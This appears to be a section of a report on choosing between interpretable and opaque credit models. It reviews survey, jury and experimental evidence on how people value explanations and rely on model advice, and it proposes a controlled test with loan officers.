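The interviewers had defined explainability strictly, as fully understanding every step from input to output. Most clinicians could do without that, but they liked a display that coloured the part of the tracing the software had used, which would let them check the result against the tracing. A loan officer can't make a similar check, because an application doesn't show whether the applicant will default. The finding is also weaker because it depends on accuracy being "guaranteed", and the main reason for wanting to understand a model is that no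 one can guarantee its accuracy for the next patient.

### Why the results conflict

People can ask for as much interpretability as they like when they rate it alone, but many accept less when more of it would mean lower accuracy. This explains most of the difference in results between Nussberger and colleagues' studies, and probably some of the difference between the two groups of doctors. It doesn't explain the results of the conjoint surveys, in which people also had to trade interpretability against accuracy.

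In a conjoint survey, a feature's weight depends on the gap in value between the best and worst levels that the researchers include. Suppose a patient values a full explanation 20 points more than none, and a system much better than a doctor five points more than one that is only as good. If these are the only two features, explanation gets 80% of the weight. Now suppose the researchers add a system much worse than a doctor, which the patient values 25 points below one that is as good as a doctor. Performance then spans 30 points and gets 60% of the weight, although the patient's preferences haven't changed.

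Ploug and colleagues did not include a system that performed worse than a doctor, because they thought no hospital would introduce one. They say that including one would probably have changed how much weight was given to performance. In the juries, by contrast, jurors who wanted a full explanation had to accept a system less accurate than a human expert.

The Danish scores allow a closer comparison. Adding the average scores for explanation and performance, and keeping everything else equal, gives:

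| System | Score |
|---|---|
| As good as a doctor, explained as well as a doctor would | 0.79 |
| Significantly better than a doctor, no explanation | −0.57 |
| As good as a doctor, explained less well | −0.59 |

The second and third rows resemble the juries' deep learning system and random forest, and the Danes were almost indifferent between them. They liked the first row far more, but the jurors had no equivalent option, which explains much of the apparent conflict. Some of the conflict is real, though, because the jurors preferred deep learning to the forest by 31 votes to five for strokes and 33 to two for kidneys. The jurors had seen figures of 95% and 85%, which may be more persuasive than the words "significantly better", and they had spent days discussing the choice.

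High stakes do not consistently lead people to prefer accuracy or interpretability. Nussberger and colleagues found that when more was at stake, people rated interpretability as more important but were also more willing to give it up for accuracy. That increase in willingness was tiny in the larger of the two slider studies, in which each person saw only one level of stakes. Stakes can't explain the juries' votes either, since the criminal justice scenario had high stakes and attracted the most votes for a full explanation. People's preferences seem to depend more on what the person affected can do with the explanation. An offender can act on one, but a kidney patient who has just received a match has little use for it.

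Danish respondents gave nearly half the total weight to having a doctor responsible for the decision. Patients may be willing to trust an opaque system if a doctor they trust is responsible for the result, though this doesn't help the doctor decide whether to believe it. People also seem to accept AI in a supporting role. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 62% of 12,652 patients were positive about hospitals using AI to assist in diagnosis. The Pew survey, which asked about providers relying on AI, found mostly discomfort, but it covered a different population. There is also some evidence against the idea that people care less about interpretability when a person makes the final decision. When Nussberger and colleagues told half of 170 people that an AI made decisions and the other half that it only advised a person, the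 two groups did not differ significantly in how important they thought interpretability was.

### Whether interpretable models are easier to understand

All of these studies assume that people would understand the explainable system. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on two public policy problems. In one, a school uses a model to predict which students will fail, so that it can offer them tutoring. In the other, a county predicts which houses are worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors can inspect them. For each problem, the researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education or property.

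Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, with or without SHAP explanations. Everyone received a description of each model and a ranking of its inputs by importance. The tree also came with a diagram, and the regression with its formula. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house, named its most important input overall, and rated how well they understood it.

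Participants did about equally well with interpretable and black-box models on both tasks, but found the interpretable models more confusing. Predictions were most often correct with a black box, without SHAP on the student task and with SHAP on the housing task. People were worst at naming the most important input when they had the tree, because they tended to pick the question at the top. Bell and colleagues conclude that extra information can confuse people, and that black boxes may be as explainable to their users as interpretable models.

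The first task doesn't show that participants understood how the black box worked, because someone who reads that a student has failed several courses can guess that any good model will predict another failure. The researchers also admit that the second task was flawed. They showed participants one student or house but asked about the whole model, and some people answered for that case instead. Neither task tested whether participants could tell what a loan officer has to know, such as why the model rejected a particular applicant and what would have changed the result.

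The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the models are equally easy to understand. The comparison used about 160 answers for each kind of model. If around 70% were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about ten percentage points in each direction.

But the result is still a reason to worry that people won't read a model even when they can. Participants could have predicted the tree's output correctly every time by following the diagram, and many evidently didn't. They spent only nine or ten minutes on the whole survey, and an officer who uses the same tree every day would probably do better. The lender should test this by timing its officers on real applications, since its requirements record allows two minutes per verdict.

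Bell and colleagues also say that black boxes may often be both the most accurate and the most explainable option. Their accuracy figures give this only limited support. The best black box for houses, XGBoost, was right on 85% of the quarter of houses it ranked highest, compared with 78% for the tree. But the black box that participants saw was a random forest, which also scored 78%. For students, the forest tied with linear regression at 70%.

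*Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* describes a user study in which people judged how explainable they found five common algorithms. The study used four datasets and covered both low-stakes and high-stakes uses. In the participants' judgement, the trade-off between performance and explainability was much less gradual than textbooks often assume, and it varied with the situation. A team therefore can't rely on a general ranking, including the table of model types at the start of this report, to predict which models its staff will find easy to follow.

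### Using these answers

Surveys and juries are good evidence of what people want explanations for, so a lender can use the jurors' reasons directly when it sets its requirements. Lending resembles their recruitment scenario more than the medical ones, because applicants can change some of what counts against them and the data reflect past human decisions. In the recruitment scenario, 27 of the 36 jurors gave up at least ten points of accuracy for some explanation, so a margin of two points looks cautious. But they did so partly because they thought several candidates might suit a job equally well, whereas the harm from a wrong lending decision is clearer.

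What people say they prefer is weak evidence of whether an explanation works. Bell and colleagues cite a study of an AI system in an employment setting, whose users preferred explanations that made no sense to them over no explanation. A lender that only asked its officers whether they liked the explanations could end up with ones that satisfy them but are useless. Stated preferences also don't show whether people make better decisions with a model they can read. Only experiments on their behaviour can test that.

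If the lender wants to consult applicants about its margin, it should show them the difference it measured. In its first test, the black box accepted about four more people per 1,000 who went on to repay, and refused two more who defaulted. The lender could ask some applicants whether they would give up full reasons in exchange for that improvement, and ask others the same question after telling them to imagine the model had wrongly refused them. If the two groups answer very differently, the lender should not treat either group's answers as the public's view.

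## How people use advice from interpretable and opaque models

A loan officer may say she trusts the decision tree and still overrule it, or she may follow it every time it is wrong.

### Trust, following advice and well-placed reliance

*Stated trust* is what people report when someone asks them. *Following* is how often, or how far, their decisions move towards the model's advice. *Well-placed reliance* means following the advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose three groups of officers decide the same 100 applications with a model that is right about 80 of them:

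| | Model's reasons hidden | Reasons shown | Reasons shown, with a warning on odd cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Right recommendations followed | 68 of 80 | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| All recommendations followed | 78 | 88 | 86 |
| Correct final decisions | 78 | 76 | 86 |

In this invented example, showing the officers the reasons made them trust the model more and follow it more often, but they made two more mistakes. The group with the warning followed the model slightly less often than the group without the warning and made ten more correct decisions.

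If the model's accuracy is $a$, officers follow a share $f$ of its right recommendations and overrule a share $o$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy of final decisions} = a f + (1-a)\,o.$$

The officers improve on the model only if they correct more mistakes than they add, which means $(1-a)\,o$ must be greater than $a(1-f)$. If the model is 80% accurate, an officer who rejects one in ten of its right recommendations has to catch more than 40% of its mistakes to beat it. If the model is 95% accurate, an officer who rejects the same share can't beat it, because she would spoil 9.5 decisions in 100 and there are only five mistakes to catch. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people and AI together often do worse than the AI alone, which is less surprising given this arithmetic.

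### Pricing apartments with a clear or a hidden model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reported four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. The two-input and eight-input versions made the same predictions for all but one apartment, and everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

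In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged 12 more. For each of the 12, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Another group had no model. These are the average results for the ten ordinary apartments:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate |
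|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People were best at predicting what the small, clear model would say, as the researchers had expected. But they did not follow it more closely than the large, hidden one. Their estimates were $4,000 further from its advice, and given the uncertainty in that difference, the small, clear model brought people at most about $10,000 closer. This is reasonable evidence that there was no large benefit, not just a failure to detect one. Every version of the model cut people's errors by at least a quarter, but people would have done better still by copying its predictions.

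People who saw the small, clear model also reported more confidence in its predictions than people who saw the large, hidden one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That confidence did not change how closely they followed the predictions, and the difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than those who could not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights made larger errors on it than those who did not, and the group with no model did better than any group that had one.

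This result counts against the argument that a readable model helps an officer allow for what it leaves out. Anyone who saw the two-input model's weights could tell that it ignored the number of bedrooms, which was shown on the screen. The researchers had also expected the clear model to help. They repeated the experiment on 750 new people with prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused the first group. The main results were the same.

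### Why seeing the weights made mistakes harder to catch

In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all 12 prices before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. The disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. People who had already studied each apartment may have noticed the odd ones before the weights could distract them. They also no longer saw their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. In the earlier experiments, people who understood the clear model well would have guessed its inflated price and may then have stayed close to it.

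The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and gave half of the participants a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. These are the average estimates for two apartments that the model overpriced, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms:

| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shown, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Weights hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
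| Weights shown, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Weights hidden, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the weights were about $110,000 worse at correcting each price. With the message, the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers attribute the original difference to information overload, with the extra detail on the screen drawing people's attention away from the apartment.

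The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure where people looked. The message would also have helped people who had noticed the third bathroom and assumed that the formula priced it correctly. The remedy matters more to the lender than the mechanism, and a program can flag applications that differ from past ones whichever model gives the advice.

The participants were members of the public doing a short task for a flat fee, so they had little reason to study every apartment. A loan officer who uses the same decision tree for a year might learn where it fails. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see how much it added to the price for a bathroom and design an apartment that it would overprice. An analyst could look for faults in the same way, even if the loan officers would miss them.

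### A field experiment in a fashion company

In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees of a large fashion company who decide how many products to send to each store. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. The employees received advice from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales for half of their decisions, and from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information about promotions and holidays for the other half.

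When the employees thought demand was highly uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and performed better with it. Where the two models were about equally good, overruling the interpretable one led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue.

The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They offer two explanations:

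- **Overconfident troubleshooting.** When the simple model recommended something surprising, employees looked for the cause, made up a story that linked its inputs to its output, and overruled it. They understood the formula, but they overestimated how well they understood the sales behind it.
- **Social proofing.** Employees could not question the opaque model in this way, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. That made them more willing to accept its advice.

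This study is more realistic than the online experiments because the employees' decisions affected actual sales. But the opaque model also had more data and the support of colleagues. Brown quotes the researchers as saying that the combination of colleagues' involvement and opacity raised acceptance, so the study can't show the effect of opacity alone. Employees may also have had good reasons for some of their doubts, since a three-week average can't anticipate a holiday, although their overruling did more harm than good overall.

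A lender could use the second explanation to the tree's advantage. Its officers have already removed patterns they could not explain and ranked the trees that tied. Colleagues who hear about this may trust the tree more than a black box from an outside vendor.

### Models that seem too simple

In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 450 students on a management course. About 94% said they would like an algorithm's advice on a managerial task, and about as many wanted to know how the algorithm worked. The students then chose which spare parts to stock under a weight limit, with advice from an algorithm that picked the parts with the most value for their weight. The advice was the best possible, but students who were told how the algorithm worked followed its advice less often than those who were not. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues found the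 same effect in a forecasting task in *Keep It Mystic?*. Explaining a simple method helped people understand it but reduced their use of it and their performance.

To find out whether the simplicity of the method was to blame, the researchers asked 509 people online to forecast demand for ten products. Participants saw ten periods of past demand, made a forecast, received the algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own. The measure of following was

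$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final forecast} - \text{initial forecast}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial forecast}}.$$

Someone who first forecasts 800, receives advice of 1,000 and settles on 900 has given the advice a weight of 50%. Everyone received the same advice. One group received no explanation, another learned that the algorithm took the average of past demand, and the last received an explanation of a neural network that had produced the same numbers. An earlier version of the paper, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, gives most of these figures:

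| | No explanation | Explained as an average | Explained as a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the method, out of 7 | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Forecasts in which people ignored the advice | 23% | 42% | 20% |
| Average error of final forecast | 111 | 135 | 107 |

The people who understood the method best used its advice least, and their errors were 21% larger than those of people who received no explanation. All three groups would have made much smaller errors by copying the algorithm, whose error was 66. Explaining the neural network slightly increased the use of advice, even though people found the network harder to understand than the average.

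Participants also rated how well the method's complexity suited the task on a seven-point scale. Those who rated it too simple gave the advice about 15 percentage points less weight for each point below "appropriate". Those who rated it too complex used the advice about as much as those who rated it appropriate. However, participants gave these ratings after finishing their forecasts, so someone who had ignored the advice might have called the method too simple to justify ignoring it.

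A second experiment supports the explanation. The researchers told everyone beforehand that demand varied randomly around a constant level, which made an average an obviously sensible method. They also replaced the neural network with a regression that checked for a trend. This time, people who knew the advice was an average used it about as much as everyone else.

An officer who first sees a tree with four questions may well think that lending is more complicated than that. The lender should explain why four questions are enough, for example by showing how little accuracy improved when the analyst added a fifth. In the experiments, describing the method without explaining why it suited the task did more harm than good.

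### Explanations when outcomes are uncertain

In demand forecasting and lending, good advice often turns out badly by chance. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues tested explanations in such a setting in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024). They analysed results from 609 people who each ran an imaginary bread shop and decided how many loaves to order every day. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for half of them, and between 50 and 950 for the rest. For 30 rounds, everyone except a control group could keep their own order or switch to the one an algorithm recommended.

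The algorithm was always the same. Some people received only general information about it. Others learned why it made its recommendations, how it calculated them step by step, or both. Another group saw the algorithm's running profit next to their own.

| Information given | Advice followed, steady demand | Advice followed, variable demand | Final trust (of 7), steady demand | Final trust (of 7), variable demand |
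|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 40.1% | 50.1% | 4.74 | 3.49 |
| Why | 41.7% | 50.8% | 4.81 | 3.63 |
| How | 29.9% | 46.1% | 4.33 | 3.51 |
| Why and how | 33.5% | 37.8% | 4.88 | 3.78 |
| Running profits | 41.2% | 54.8% | 5.23 | 4.48 |

People facing variable demand followed the advice about ten percentage points more often than those with steady demand, but reported about one point less trust. The researchers suggest that people facing variable demand trusted their own judgement even less.

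People followed the algorithm about nine points less when given an explanation of both why and how than when given general information. Explaining only how reduced following by about seven points, just short of the usual standard of significance. Altintas and colleagues attribute this to "computational overconfidence", in which people who could work through the calculation believed they could improve on it. Only 52 of the 609 people earned more than the algorithm, and people would have earned about 10% more on average by always following it.

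Seeing the running profits raised trust without reducing the use of advice. The comparison is not fully randomised, because the researchers recruited the group that saw them four months after the others. Still, a lender could easily copy the idea by showing officers how the loans they approved against the model's advice turned out.

### What the experiments imply for the choice of model

In some experiments, people relied more on a model when they knew more about it. Altintas and colleagues cite examples from clinical diagnosis and detecting deception, and the explanation of the neural network had a similar effect. But relying more on a model is an improvement only when its advice is better than people's own judgement. This was nearly always true in the forecasting and bread shop experiments, so people were right to follow the advice more, but those experiments can't show whether a readable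 model helps people catch its mistakes. The apartment experiments tested this and found that a readable model made people worse at catching mistakes unless something else drew their attention to the unusual cases.

Most of these experiments also varied what people saw of a single algorithm, so they are better evidence about how to display a model than about which model to choose. A lender can use a decision tree, ask the officer for her own view first, and then show her the tree's result, with the option to click to see the path that led to it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest both asking first and hiding a model's workings until someone wants them, although they did not directly test either as a remedy. The analyst, the auditor and the refused applicant would still get the benefits of a readable model. A lender with a black box couldn't show the officer a readable path if she asked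 for one.

These results give little support to the strongest claim for interpretable models, that people make better decisions because they can follow the reasoning. A team that chooses an interpretable model for that reason should test whether its own staff make better decisions with it.

### Testing the shortlisted models with their users

How officers use a model can easily matter more than the difference in performance between two models. In the lender's first test, the challenger scored 1.2 points higher than the simple model. If officers rejected two more of every 100 correct recommendations from the challenger, they would lose about 1.5 points, more than its lead. The lender should therefore run a test with officers before making its final choice.

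**The arms.** The lender assigns 40 officers at random to four groups of ten, borrowing some from other branches if necessary:

1. No model.
2. The tree's verdict, with its route hidden.
3. The tree's verdict and route.
4. The black box's verdict, with the explanation that officers would receive in practice.

The choice between the models depends on comparing the third and fourth groups. Comparing the second and third shows whether seeing the route helps. Each officer should use only one version, because what they learn from a clear model carries over to later decisions. In a pilot for the apartment experiments, people who had seen the small, clear model later made estimates closer to its predictions, even before they saw those predictions.

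**The cases.** Every officer decides the same 120 applications, which neither model has seen. At two minutes each, this takes four hours:

- *A hundred ordinary applications* with known outcomes, half of them from people who defaulted. With one point for each correct decision, this even mix gives defaulters and repayers equal weight, as the lender's usual measure does.
- *Ten planted errors* that mislead both models. For example, a clerk has entered savings of £15,000 and the attached bank statement shows £1,500, or a letter on file says that the applicant's employer is closing. Two senior officers agree on the right answers beforehand.
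- *Ten odd applications* that both models get right, so that officers can't score well by overruling everything unusual.

The comparison would be unfair if a planted error caused only one of the models to make a mistake. The apartment researchers had this problem with their real one-bedroom apartment, because the two versions of the model made different predictions for it. They also put their unusual apartments last, because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. The lender can avoid this loss of trust by not telling officers the outcomes until the end.

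Officers also need to know what they are trying to achieve. *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) criticises studies that define the decision task so loosely that it is hard to say that anyone decided badly. The lender should tell officers the share of defaulters among the ordinary applications, how it will score their decisions, and how accurate their model was in testing.

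**The outcomes.** The lender chooses the main measure in advance and uses the others to explain the result:

| Measure | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions on the ordinary applications | The main comparison between the models |
| Share of right recommendations followed | Shows whether officers waste good advice |
| Share of wrong recommendations overruled | Shows whether officers catch ordinary mistakes |
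| Planted errors caught | Shows whether officers notice what the model can't |
| Odd but correct cases overruled | Shows whether officers reject anything unusual |
| Accuracy of the reasons officers write for refusals | Shows whether applicants would get the real reasons |
| Time per application | Checks the two-minute limit |
| Stated trust | Helps with training, but does not decide the choice |

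The main measure excludes the planted errors because they are far more common in the test than in real applications. Including them would exaggerate the value of catching them.

A test of this size can detect only large effects. With 1,000 ordinary decisions in each group, the 95% interval for a difference in accuracy is about four points either way, and somewhat wider because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the test could not confirm a gap of 1.2 points. But if officers with the hidden tree caught 50 of their group's 100 planted errors and officers with the visible route caught 30, the interval for the difference would run from about seven to 33 points. The lender would then have good reason to change the display, perhaps by adding a warning on unusual applications, and test it again.

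The test should also match how officers will work. If they will record their own decision before seeing the model's, they should do the same in the test, because that step alone may have removed the clear model's disadvantage in the third apartment experiment.

How often people follow advice can also change after the test. In the bread shop experiment, people with steady demand followed the advice about four percentage points more often with every ten rounds, while people with variable demand followed it about seven points less often. The lender should log each time an officer overrules the tree, with the reason, and compare how often officers follow the advice with how often they did in the test. If officers start to overrule the tree far more often, the tree's own accuracy will no longer be a good measure of the decisions applicants receive.
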